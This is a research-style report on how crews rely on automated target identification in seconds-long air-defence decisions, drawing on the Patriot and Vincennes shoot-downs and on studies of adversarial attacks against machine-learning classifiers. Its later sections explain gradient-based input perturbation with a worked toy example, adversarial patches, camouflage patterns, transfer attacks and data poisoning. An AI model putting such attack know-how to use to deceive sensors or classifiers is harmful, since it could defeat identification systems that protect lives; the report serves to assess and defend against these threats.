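# Trust in split-second military decisions that rest on machine-learning classifiers an enemy can deceive

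## What is decided in seconds, and what does the classifier contribute?

Crews on warships, in air-defence batteries and in command posts have to work out what an object on their sensors is and whether to shoot at it. Engineers have been handing parts of this task to computers for half a century. Aegis, the combat system of American destroyers and cruisers, is built around a radar that detects and tracks objects automatically, and the first development model went to sea on a test ship in 1973, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Older automation applies rules that engineers wrote, whereas machine-learning software extracts a pattern from many examples. A *classifier* is a model trained this way that assigns an input, such as an image or a radar track, to a category, usually with a score.

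An enemy has a strong reason to make the classifier assign the wrong label. It can do this by changing what the sensors receive, without breaking into any computer. The classifier's good record is then weak evidence that the next label will be correct. Users with minutes to decide can look for other evidence, but those with only seconds must mostly decide beforehand how much to rely on the label.

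### From radar echo to firing decision

Suppose a destroyer is guarding an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen began firing drones and missiles at ships in late 2023. An unknown object is flying towards the carrier at 340 knots. It may be a drone or one of the carrier's own jets returning. The case is a composite, but its main elements come from a former destroyer captain's account in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025). He said such an object at 10,000 feet would make him think first of an F/A-18 fighter. An enemy drone can appear on the same bearing and at the same range, perhaps somewhat lower.

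The ship begins with a radar echo, which may come from nothing of interest. Airborne sand produces long streaks that look like something approaching at 780 knots and then vanish. Software joins successive echoes into a *track*, its estimate of one moving object. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) explains that a typical rule opens a track when four echoes out of seven chances fall where a single object would produce them. The paper covers the Ship Self-Defense System, which connects the sensors and weapons of American carriers and amphibious ships. For urgent threats, the system can open a track on one to three echoes, because the radar also measures closing speed accurately and random clutter rarely imitates a threat's closing speed.

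Next, officers label the track, a step navies call combat identification. The Naval Postgraduate School describes the output as friendly, hostile or neutral. The evidence includes speed, height, heading and the reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer with a code. Officers do much of this by selecting the track on a screen, querying it and checking again, which they call "hook and look". A classifier at this step would take the track's motion and perhaps its radar signature, and return something like "hostile, 0.93".

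The 0.93 is the *score*, which expresses how strongly the input fits the category. A *threshold* is the score at which the system treats the label as good enough to act on, whether by sounding an alarm or launching a missile. A returning jet labeled "hostile" is a *false alarm*, and a drone labeled "friendly" is a *missed threat*. Lowering the threshold for "hostile" reduces missed threats but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors unless every drone scores higher for "hostile" than every jet.

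The Ship Self-Defense System has a score and a threshold too, though engineers derived them from a formula and no model learned them. When the system opens a track, Thomas and colleagues compute

quality = log₁₀(1 / F),

where F is the expected number of false tracks per hour. A quality of 2 means one false track in 100 hours; a quality of 5 means one in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. If the track meets preset self-defence criteria and its quality suffices, the system engages it automatically. If the quality is too low, the system waits for the next echo and revises the figure using the probability that clutter alone would have produced that echo:

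P = 1 − (1 − A/G)ᴺ.

Here A is the size of the window in which the next echo should appear, G the size of the defended region and N the number of echoes per scan in that region. With a window one-thousandth the size of the region and 50 echoes, P is about 5 per cent. The resulting score concerns only whether a real object is there, but the case of the 340-knot track depends on whose object it is.

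The label then appears on screens in the combat information center, where 10 to 20 sailors work under a tactical action officer. Ships share labels over a datalink, and the air-defence commander can impose a label on a track even if another ship's crew disagrees. Sometimes the radar or the sailors swap two neighbouring tracks, so a correct label ends up on the wrong object. The decision to fire comes last. In *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024), Commander Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer USS Carney said the crew had to ask whether the missile was inbound, whether it was within reach of their weapons, and whether anyone was out on deck. He said this took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish.

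Robertson was speaking of ballistic missiles, which travel at about five times the speed of sound. Another destroyer captain, Commander Justin Smith of USS Mason, gave CBS's *60 Minutes* a similar figure. He said he can see such a missile one to two minutes out and has 9 to 15 seconds to choose his action (Rev transcript, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*).

A missile that skims the waves leaves less time to respond, because the curve of the Earth hides it until it is close. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) puts the radar horizon for such a missile at about 10 nautical miles. At half a nautical mile per second, the missile arrives 20 seconds after it appears. A manual decision typically takes 15 seconds, which leaves five to form the track, launch a weapon and let it reach the missile. They concluded that this sequence could not include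 a human decision. A low object flying at 340 knots would take about 106 seconds to cover the same distance.

The fastest threats can be easier to identify than slower ones. One serving officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile from Yemen is recognizable by its speed and origin, while drones "just act like airplanes". A classifier that separates kinds of aircraft adds little against such a missile but could help a good deal with drones, especially when fifteen aircraft and several drones are in the air together, or when the crew notices one of them late. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile that had come within about a mile. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* reports that the ship used Phalanx, an automated, radar-guided gun that serves as the last line of defence.

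### How much the machine may do alone

Suppose the 340-knot track is now labelled "hostile". In one arrangement, the machine only displays the label, and a person must order any use of weapons. In a second, the machine announces that it will engage and does so unless someone vetoes it in time. In a third, it engages on its own within set limits. People then make their decision in advance, by choosing which speeds, heights, directions and identities qualify and by switching on the automatic mode. The US Navy calls these preset rules "doctrine".

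With only five seconds to use it, the veto keeps a person in charge in little more than name. Prengaman and colleagues openly acknowledged that automatic engagement carried a chance of false engagement "with little or no time for intervention". They responded by limiting the error rate of each step according to the harm it could do, since pointing a guidance radar at a false track is much more tolerable than firing a missile at one. They also saw that the design's use would depend on trust, because a few engagements of non-existent objects would make commanders lose confidence in the system and might lead them to stop using its automatic modes.

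Published accounts of close-in ship defence describe little machine learning. The Ship Self-Defense System combines doctrine with the clutter statistics given above, and Phalanx is an older kind of computer-controlled gun. Learned classifiers for air tracks appear in the open literature as prototypes, though secret systems may be further along. *Design, Demonstration, and Proof of Concept Using the Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XAI)* (Zhao, Kendall and Schwamm, 2021) describes a trial of one prototype on data from RIMPAC, a multinational naval exercise. The classifier sorted tracks into military aircraft and others, and its display showed alerts with reasons.

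In September 2026 the Pentagon was asking industry for AI tools to make sense of space and missile threats, because existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects", according to the solicitation quoted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). The following month, *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (Naval Today, 2026) reported a purchase for American destroyers, but for detecting other vessels, where a crew usually has longer to think.

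Machine learning is already used in targeting that runs over minutes or hours. American staffs build target lists with the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and machine learning to find and identify objects. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), one Army corps used it to match, with only twenty people, a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly brought senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. But in tests from 2024, the latest made public, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks.

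In principle, a staff with an hour can catch such errors by comparing a second image or asking another analyst. That advantage shrinks as target lists grow. War on the Rocks reports roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds, and an official goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Many people work in parallel, so these averages don't show how long anyone spends on a target. But they suggest that the volume of targets can make slow targeting resemble the ship's problem.

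### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

*Trust* is a user's attitude that a system will serve the user's goal under uncertainty and risk. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, and it can differ from stated trust. A tactical action officer may doubt the "hostile" label on the 340-knot track and fire anyway, because waiting seems worse. Another may trust the classifier and still call the carrier to ask where its jets are.

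Robertson told reporters that he needed "100% confidence" in his watch teams and systems, which is understandable for a captain. *Calibrated trust*, however, varies with how dependable the system is in the conditions at hand. It should fall when the radar is full of sand or the IFF equipment is faulty, which requires someone to know about the fault. On 22 December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 on its landing approach for a Houthi cruise missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected. The cruiser fired a second missile that passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports from the Navy's investigation that the cruiser's IFF was not working and that the sailors on watch did not know it. The investigators still judged the decision of the cruiser's captain wrong on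 the information available to him. The false alarm arose from ordinary error, not deception, and the published account blames no learned classifier.

*Automation bias* means following a machine's wrong output (which Kahn and colleagues call an error of commission) or failing to act because the machine gave none (an error of omission). In the opening engagement, firing on the jet because the screen shows "hostile", despite a friendly IFF reply, would be an error of commission, and ignoring the drone because no alarm sounded would be an error of omission. *Algorithm aversion*, the opposite failing, means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is correct or more reliable than the alternative. An officer who has had three false alarms that morning might dismiss a correct warning about the drone. Kahn and colleagues classify USS Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988 as algorithm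 aversion.

Deception makes these categories harder to tell apart. If an officer overrides a classifier that is right 99 times in 100 because they suspect the enemy is manipulating the radar picture, the decision looks like aversion statistically, but it may be good judgement in that case.

### Why past accuracy is weak evidence against an enemy

*Assurance* is justified confidence that a system will behave as required in a stated setting, here that the classifier will tell drones from jets over the Red Sea. For ordinary failures the method is familiar. Engineers run the classifier over many recorded tracks, count the mistakes and expect a similar rate at sea, as long as the traffic at sea resembles the recordings. In symbols, the measured error rate is

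p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ,

where each p is the share of one kind of track in the test and each e is the classifier's error rate on that kind.

An enemy can change how often each kind of track appears. Suppose 1 per cent of the test tracks are drones that fly a jet's landing approach, and the classifier labels all of them friendly but gets everything else right. Its accuracy on the test is 99 per cent. An enemy who discovers the gap can send only drones that fly this way, and the classifier's accuracy against them will be zero, although nobody has touched the software. Flying a drone this way is a form of *spoofing*, which means deliberately changing what a sensor receives so that the classifier gives a wrong output. Fitting the drone with a reflector that imitates a jet's echo would be another. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) points out that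 the deceiver needs access only to the scene in front of the system's sensors, not to the system itself.

Rule-based defences have a similar weakness. Thomas and colleagues could require "many, many years" between false engagements because their formula assumes that stray echoes are random, which is not true of false echoes that an enemy places on purpose. Redundancy has a similar limit. Prengaman and colleagues estimated that two sensors, each 95 per cent effective, would together reach 99.75 per cent if they fail independently. They advised combining different types of sensor, partly to resist countermeasures, but an attacker who can fool both sensors at once removes the gain from adding the second.

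Gaps are harder to foresee in a learned classifier than in a written rule. An officer can read a rule about speed and height and consider how a drone might evade it. With a learned classifier, Waltzman and Szayna write, operators may know what it was meant to learn but cannot be sure what it did learn. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, adds that the conditions under which attacks on such classifiers succeed are usually unintuitive to people, and that military systems will operate where the enemy has the time and ability to create those conditions. The enemy still has to find a case where the classifier fails and then reproduce it with a real aircraft, in real weather, in front of a radar it does not own. Anyone who claims that a classifier resists deception therefore has to state what they assume the attacker knows and can change, which an accuracy figure leaves out.

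## What do past errors show about relying on automated identification?

Investigations of accidental shoot-downs are some of the best evidence of how crews use a machine's output in quick, life-or-death decisions. In 2003, batteries of Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, destroyed a British jet and an American one in separate incidents. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner with some 290 people aboard. The Patriot crews seem to have trusted their system too much, and the official records support this fairly well. Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes's crew as having trusted theirs too little, which the records support only in part.

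### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming directly at them. They sent an identification friend-or-foe challenge and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly. This account comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. The Cove, an Australian Army professional-development site, gives three minutes from the system's classification of the aircraft to its destruction, but that includes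 the missile's flight, so the two figures can both be right.

Patriot's computer applied written rules that identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent fitted them. Broad criteria have the same effect as a low threshold. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

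The crew lacked almost everything that could have corrected the classification. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, and a working encrypted reply would have prevented the classification. Coalition aircraft also answered to simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider air picture.

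According to the board, the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered generic threats but neglected the specific Iraqi threat and how to recognize false alarms. The board added that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. That is easier to say in hindsight, because a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile would have spent much of their only minute waiting for a reclassification that would not happen.

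The crew followed a wrong output, so this was literally automation bias, but it is harder to call it careless. They made the check available to them, and the missing reply agreed with the symbol. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules of engagement and without negligence, and its officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concern Patriot's criteria, rules, training, procedures and isolation. These factors suggest that, before the Tornado took off, the Army had largely determined how much the crew would rely on the symbol.

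In the second case, several people agreed on the same wrong answer. On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The command centre ordered two missiles launched, and they killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), each report made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

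As with a ship's paired sensors, agreement between the batteries justifies that much confidence only when their errors are independent. If some feature of the jet's track misleads both batteries, the second will agree whenever the first is wrong, so its report adds no evidence. Here the second battery was the same type as the first, and the command centre was partly repeating what the first had told it.

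Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile, and the newspaper's account gives no decision time. *Blue On Blue*, a television investigation (Riggs, 2004), asked whether chronic problems with the upgraded Patriot had contributed. A press article reprinted in the AI Incident Database quotes the broadcaster's description of "spurious targets" that the system identified as incoming ballistic missiles. Central Command's published findings neither confirm nor exclude this journalist's claim. The same article describes a third incident, in which an American F-16 pilot learned that a radar was targeting him, assumed it was Iraqi and fired on a Patriot battery.

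The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the cases together and found that IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed. It also described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and its operators as trained to trust the software. That design would suit a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days of the campaign Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

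Suppose the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile and never missed a real one. With those numbers of sorties and missiles, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong, even though it was right about 99.99 per cent of the aircraft. An operator who had learned to trust the system from its performance against missiles would have had little idea of this. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training.

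### Iran Air 655: what Aegis recorded and what the crew believed

Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Kahn and others, write that in 1988 Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts the first half of this claim. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in it that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People decided what type of aircraft it was, and the ship's radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one.

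On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with civilian traffic. The ship's radar picked up the airliner at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule. About three minutes after detection, he saw an IFF reply in Mode II with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that tag on the large screen in front of the captain.

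The airliner was not sending that code. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped for Mode II. The supervisor had read the code on a separate indicator that picked up replies from whatever range the operator had set. That range did not move with the selected track, and he had set it over the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main system, which matched each IFF reply to a particular track, never recorded a Mode II reply for the airliner.

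The crew's beliefs then diverged further from the data on the system's tapes. The table compares that data with the crew's report to their superiors later that day.

| | On the Aegis tapes | In the ship's report |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, and no other | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Altitude near the time of firing | About 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
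| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Type of aircraft | None that the sensors could establish | F-14 |

The investigators never fully explained the imaginary descent. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening misperceive whatever does not fit. A mix-up of tracks may also have played a part. The airliner first appeared on the ships' datalink as track 4474 and later became track 4131. Less than two minutes before firing, an operator briefly called up 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 knots in the ship's report, which suggests a mix-up but does not establish one, because the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet.

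Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and he relied on an experienced officer to keep him informed about aircraft. This officer heard shouted reports that the aircraft was descending and passed them on as fact. A glance at his console would have shown it climbing. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and that data meant nothing to him at that point. The large screens did not show altitude in real time, so they could not have revealed the error.

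His testimony, which describes preferring colleagues over a display, is the closest the record comes to algorithm aversion. The rest of the crew still believed one machine reading, the Mode II code on the separate indicator, and neglected better ones from the main system. Aegis correctly recorded a climbing aircraft inside an airway, transmitting a code that both airliners and military aircraft used, but it gave no identification that anyone could have rejected.

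The senior officers disagreed about whether closer attention to the system would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted this. He argued that without the F-14 tag, the track would still have been "assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

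The conduct of another ship's crew is some evidence against Crowe's view. USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was following the same aircraft. Two of her crew judged it to be an Iranian pilgrim flight, and her captain decided it was not a threat and turned his attention to another track. His decision was easier, though, because the aircraft was going to pass his ship and he was not fighting gunboats. On the Vincennes, an officer jumped up and called out that it was a "possible" commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the ship continued to send warnings to an "Iranian F-14".

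### Training and authority in the Army and the Navy

In a Patriot battery, the software identified the object and the crew had to find a reason to doubt it, which their training had done little to help them do. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that Patriot's control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". It also said that controllers should be able to speak directly to aircraft.

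On the Vincennes, people assigned the aircraft's identity, a superior agreed with the plan to engage, and the captain turned the firing key himself. One of the ship's Phalanx guns was out of action, and the other was set to automatic with "hold fire" on. The crew had also practised judgement in a way the Patriot crews had not. In the Philippines that May, they had picked out attacking aircraft from ordinary traffic near an air base, and they went through three exercises on the rules of engagement. They missed two more because the Navy sent the ship to the Gulf early.

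The captain also had the authority to reorganise his watch. He moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside his own, and an officer who had not finished qualifying took over the vacant post. Crist thought the change removed a check on reports from the consoles.

The Vincennes therefore already had much of the human control that the Defense Science Board later wanted for Patriot, and the people exercising that control made the fatal errors. Giving operators more authority helps only if they have evidence from a different source than the label, and time to examine it. A crew may also believe it has such evidence when it does not, as happened aboard the USS Gettysburg, whose IFF was faulty on the night she shot down an American jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the datalink between ships and aircraft, had also been failing for weeks and was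 down for about three hours earlier that evening. It also reports that observers aboard believed all friendly aircraft had landed, when two jets still in the air were labeled "unknown".

Training was rushed in that case too. The Gettysburg and her carrier had been apart for nearly 60 per cent of their time under way, and one official in the group said he would have liked to sail together for longer than two days. The battle watch captain did not give any order to stop until almost five minutes after the shooting began.

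A few accidents from different wars cannot show which service relied on automation more wisely. Patriot's main task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, and crews who hesitated over every symbol might have let some through. None of the nine missiles that threatened the defended areas caused damage or deaths.

### Learned classifiers and suspected deception

In their published findings, investigators did not blame a learned classifier for any of these shoot-downs. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that older, rule-based automation often performs poorly in situations its rules were not written for. The Tornado shoot-down was one such situation. The British board could read the criteria and see that they were too broad, but a neural network has no such criteria for investigators to read. Horowitz and colleagues add that false data can make these networks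 wrong with high confidence, in which case the crew would get no warning from the confidence score.

One recent incident involved newer AI, but little about it is public. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* mentions that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial vessel after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and open-source data led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article mentions the case in a single sentence, without naming the ship or the software or explaining who discovered the mistake. It uses the case to illustrate the danger of mixing data from many sources, and does not claim that anyone had planted false data. Analysts assessing a ship's cargo would also normally have more time for checking than someone deciding whether to fire on an aircraft. The case is a reason to ask for a proper inquiry,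 but it can't yet support conclusions about how much the analysts trusted the system.

The published findings do not attribute any of the shoot-downs to enemy deception, but the possibility of deception still affected how officers weighed the evidence about Iran Air 655. Crowe argued that a correct Mode III reading would have settled little, because an attacker might send the same code as camouflage. He also argued that an attacker would probably prefer to fly in an airway if it confused his target. Observers had seen Iranian military aircraft use every IFF mode and sometimes follow commercial routes, which supported his view. An enemy could therefore easily copy these signs of an airliner, and officers who knew this had a reason to discount them even when they were genuine. The steady climb, which the officer advising Rogers did not check, was harder to explain away because the crew treated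 a descent as a sign of attack, although Crowe thought that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked.

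## How can an enemy make a classifier wrong, and how practical is it?

An aircraft that transmits an airliner's code exploits a sign that officers know about. A learned classifier may also respond to details that no officer would look for, and an attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which details to change. An *adversarial example* is an input computed or designed to make a particular kind of model err. Researchers can easily produce them on a computer. Making one work on a real vehicle viewed by a distant sensor is much harder, and an enemy often has simpler ways to cause the same error.

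### Why a small change can flip a label

Consider a toy classifier for aircraft that uses two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One, a, expresses how low the object flies, and the other, b, how strong its radar echo is. The classifier computes

z = 12a − 8b − 1.4

and converts z into a score for "hostile":

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A drone with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 has z = 2.6 and a score of 0.93. If the threshold is 0.5, the label changes at the line z = 0, called the *decision boundary*. The attacker needs to get the drone across it.

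The *loss* is a number that grows as the model's score for the correct label falls. Here it is −ln p, or about 0.07 for the drone. The *gradient* of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each feature. For this drone it is about −0.83 for a and +0.55 for b, so the loss rises if the drone flies higher and returns a stronger echo. Engineers train a model by using gradients to adjust its weights (here 12 and −8) until the loss is low. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input until the loss is high. The attacker's problem is to

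maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i,

where x is the original input, δ the change, f the model, y the correct label, L the loss and ε the largest change the attacker can make to any one feature.

If ε is 0.15, the enemy's best choice is to lower a to 0.45 and raise b to 0.55. Then z = −0.4, the score drops to 0.40, and the drone no longer counts as hostile. Raising both features by 0.15 is just as large a change, but it lifts the score to 0.96. A classifier can therefore cope well with random disturbance and still fail when an enemy chooses the direction of the change.

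Images make this easier because they have many features. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each had a weight of size 0.1, shifting every number by 0.01 in the right direction would move z by about 3.1, slightly more than in the drone example. A person would hardly see the change in the picture. Real networks aren't simple weighted sums, so a gradient describes them only near the input where it was calculated. Stronger attacks therefore take small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

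Changing every pixel requires access to the image after the camera has taken it. An enemy who can reach only the scene can instead use an *adversarial patch*, such as a sticker on a roof, which changes only one region of the image but can contain any colours. The patch can be small because a strong pattern can outweigh the evidence from the rest of the picture.

### What a pattern has to survive outdoors

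A patch on a vehicle has to work from distances and angles that its owner does not control, in changing light and weather, through sensor noise, and in one video frame after another. Attackers therefore design the patch to maximise the classifier's average loss over many images and random rotations, sizes and brightness levels, using only colours that a printer can reproduce.

A patch that has to work on every vehicle and from every view is much weaker than one made for a single image. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested both kinds in simulated overhead images, against a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. Patches computed separately for each image, with free choice of colours, made the model lose 47 per cent of the vehicle pixels outside the patch. A single patch used for every vehicle and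 view made it lose 6.5 per cent of those pixels, and a printable version made it lose 3 per cent. Most of the vehicle pixels that the general-purpose patch hid were ones it physically covered.

Distance degrades the patch further by blurring it. In the study's set-up, one image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a patch two metres wide was about 36 pixels across. The patch was 256 cells across, so the camera averaged a block about seven cells wide into each pixel, and finer detail never reached the model. For views from nearly overhead, the simulated success rate fell from 69 per cent at 19 to 30 metres to 18 per cent at 30 to 40 metres, and to 4 per cent above 50 metres. Across all altitudes, the patch succeeded 29 per cent of the time when viewed from within 10 degrees of vertical and never beyond 60 degrees.

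An attacker needs different materials to deceive other sensors. A thermal camera detects heat, so the attacker has to create warm and cold areas. Printed colours matter only if they change the temperature. *Synthetic aperture radar* (SAR) builds a picture from radar echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path, and it works at night and through cloud. To alter the picture, the attacker has to change the radar energy that comes back, using reflectors, absorbing material or a transmitter.

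Computed patterns are only one way to cause a wrong label. A *decoy* adds a false object, such as a dummy launcher. Ordinary camouflage makes a real object resemble its background, and a jammer sends false signals to the sensor. All three can fool people as well as machines, and none requires knowledge of the classifier. An attacker can also corrupt the training data, often called *poisoning*, by planting misleading examples before engineers train the model. This is not spoofing, because it changes nothing the sensor receives in battle, but the planted examples can make the model err later when a particular patch appears. *AutoDetect* (2025), which proposes a way to find poisoned images in military datasets, leaves open whether poisoning is a realistic threat to military object detectors.

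### How much the attacker must know

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has an exact copy of the model and can calculate its gradients. An attacker without a copy can train a substitute and find inputs that fool it. These inputs often fool the target too, which researchers call *transfer*.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, measured how much each piece of knowledge helped an attacker (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). The researchers trained a small network to sort pictures into ten everyday categories, such as cars, dogs and ships. It classified 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it with a one-step gradient method that could change every pixel.

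| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The exact model | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy therefore raised the defender's accuracy under attack by ten percentage points at most. When the attacker's own training pictures were blurred, as they might be if a different sensor had taken them, accuracy under attack rose only to 20 per cent. The experiment probably overstates the attacker's success, though. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures were so uniform that any substitute model would closely resemble the target, and they advise the Pentagon to repeat the test on its real models. An attacker would also find military radar data harder to obtain than everyday photographs.

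An attacker with *query access*, which falls between full access and none, can submit inputs and see the outputs. Zhang and colleagues cite FAKEBOB, a 2021 attack on speaker recognition that needs only this level of access. An enemy can't normally feed test tracks to a warship and read the scores, but it might capture or buy the same equipment, or fly aircraft past the ship and note which ones provoke a reaction.

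A pattern designed to fool one detector (a model that locates and labels objects in a picture) fools others to widely varying degrees. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes patterns that look like ordinary splinter camouflage. The researchers fixed a palette of camouflage colours, used one detector to compute the arrangement of the colour patches, and digitally dressed simulated people in the result. On other versions from the same YOLO family of detectors, average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards correct detections, fell by 0.37 on average compared with random patterns in the same colours. The drops ranged from 0.18 to 0.51. Recolouring the patterns with another palette largely removed the effect, so they may work less well once paint or cloth fades or gets muddy. The researchers did not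 test the patterns physically.

*VFACamou* (2026) reports attack scores of 40.3 to 95.6 for another clothing pattern against eight detectors, where higher is better for the attacker. An older method scores 0.1 to 47.8 against the same detectors. An attacker who guesses the wrong detector may therefore have a pattern that does almost nothing, and has no way to find out before using it.

### RAND's tests with cameras, radar and sound

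Zhang and colleagues at RAND built their study around a search for one valuable enemy vehicle. American software searches camera images, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted communications, combines the findings, and passes detections to people to confirm. The enemy wants the software to miss the vehicle. The study excludes decoys and attacks from inside the network, where an intruder could do more harm than by altering pixels.

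In the camera test, a drone followed a Jeep around a desert property in California, with and without printed patches on the vehicle and beside its route. The researchers computed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors. The patches reduced detection almost to zero when inserted digitally into the detectors' own datasets. In the desert, they had some effect at an altitude of about 100 feet, where the software mistook the Jeep for two objects. Higher up, the camera could not resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work from the distance at which a surveillance aircraft might operate.

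In the technical paper on the same experiment, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) more bluntly call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". They also say they judged some results by eye and did not explore the possible conditions systematically. None of the detectors suited the site particularly well, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch.

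In theory, repeated frames help the defender. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a patch fooled the detector in 99 per cent of frames, the detector would still spot the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in a video with 30 frames a second. As with paired sensors, this holds only if the errors are independent. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a patch that works at one angle will probably keep working until the angle changes. A delay of 3.3 seconds is also short in a long search, but it would use up most of the five seconds that a sea-skimming missile leaves the defender.

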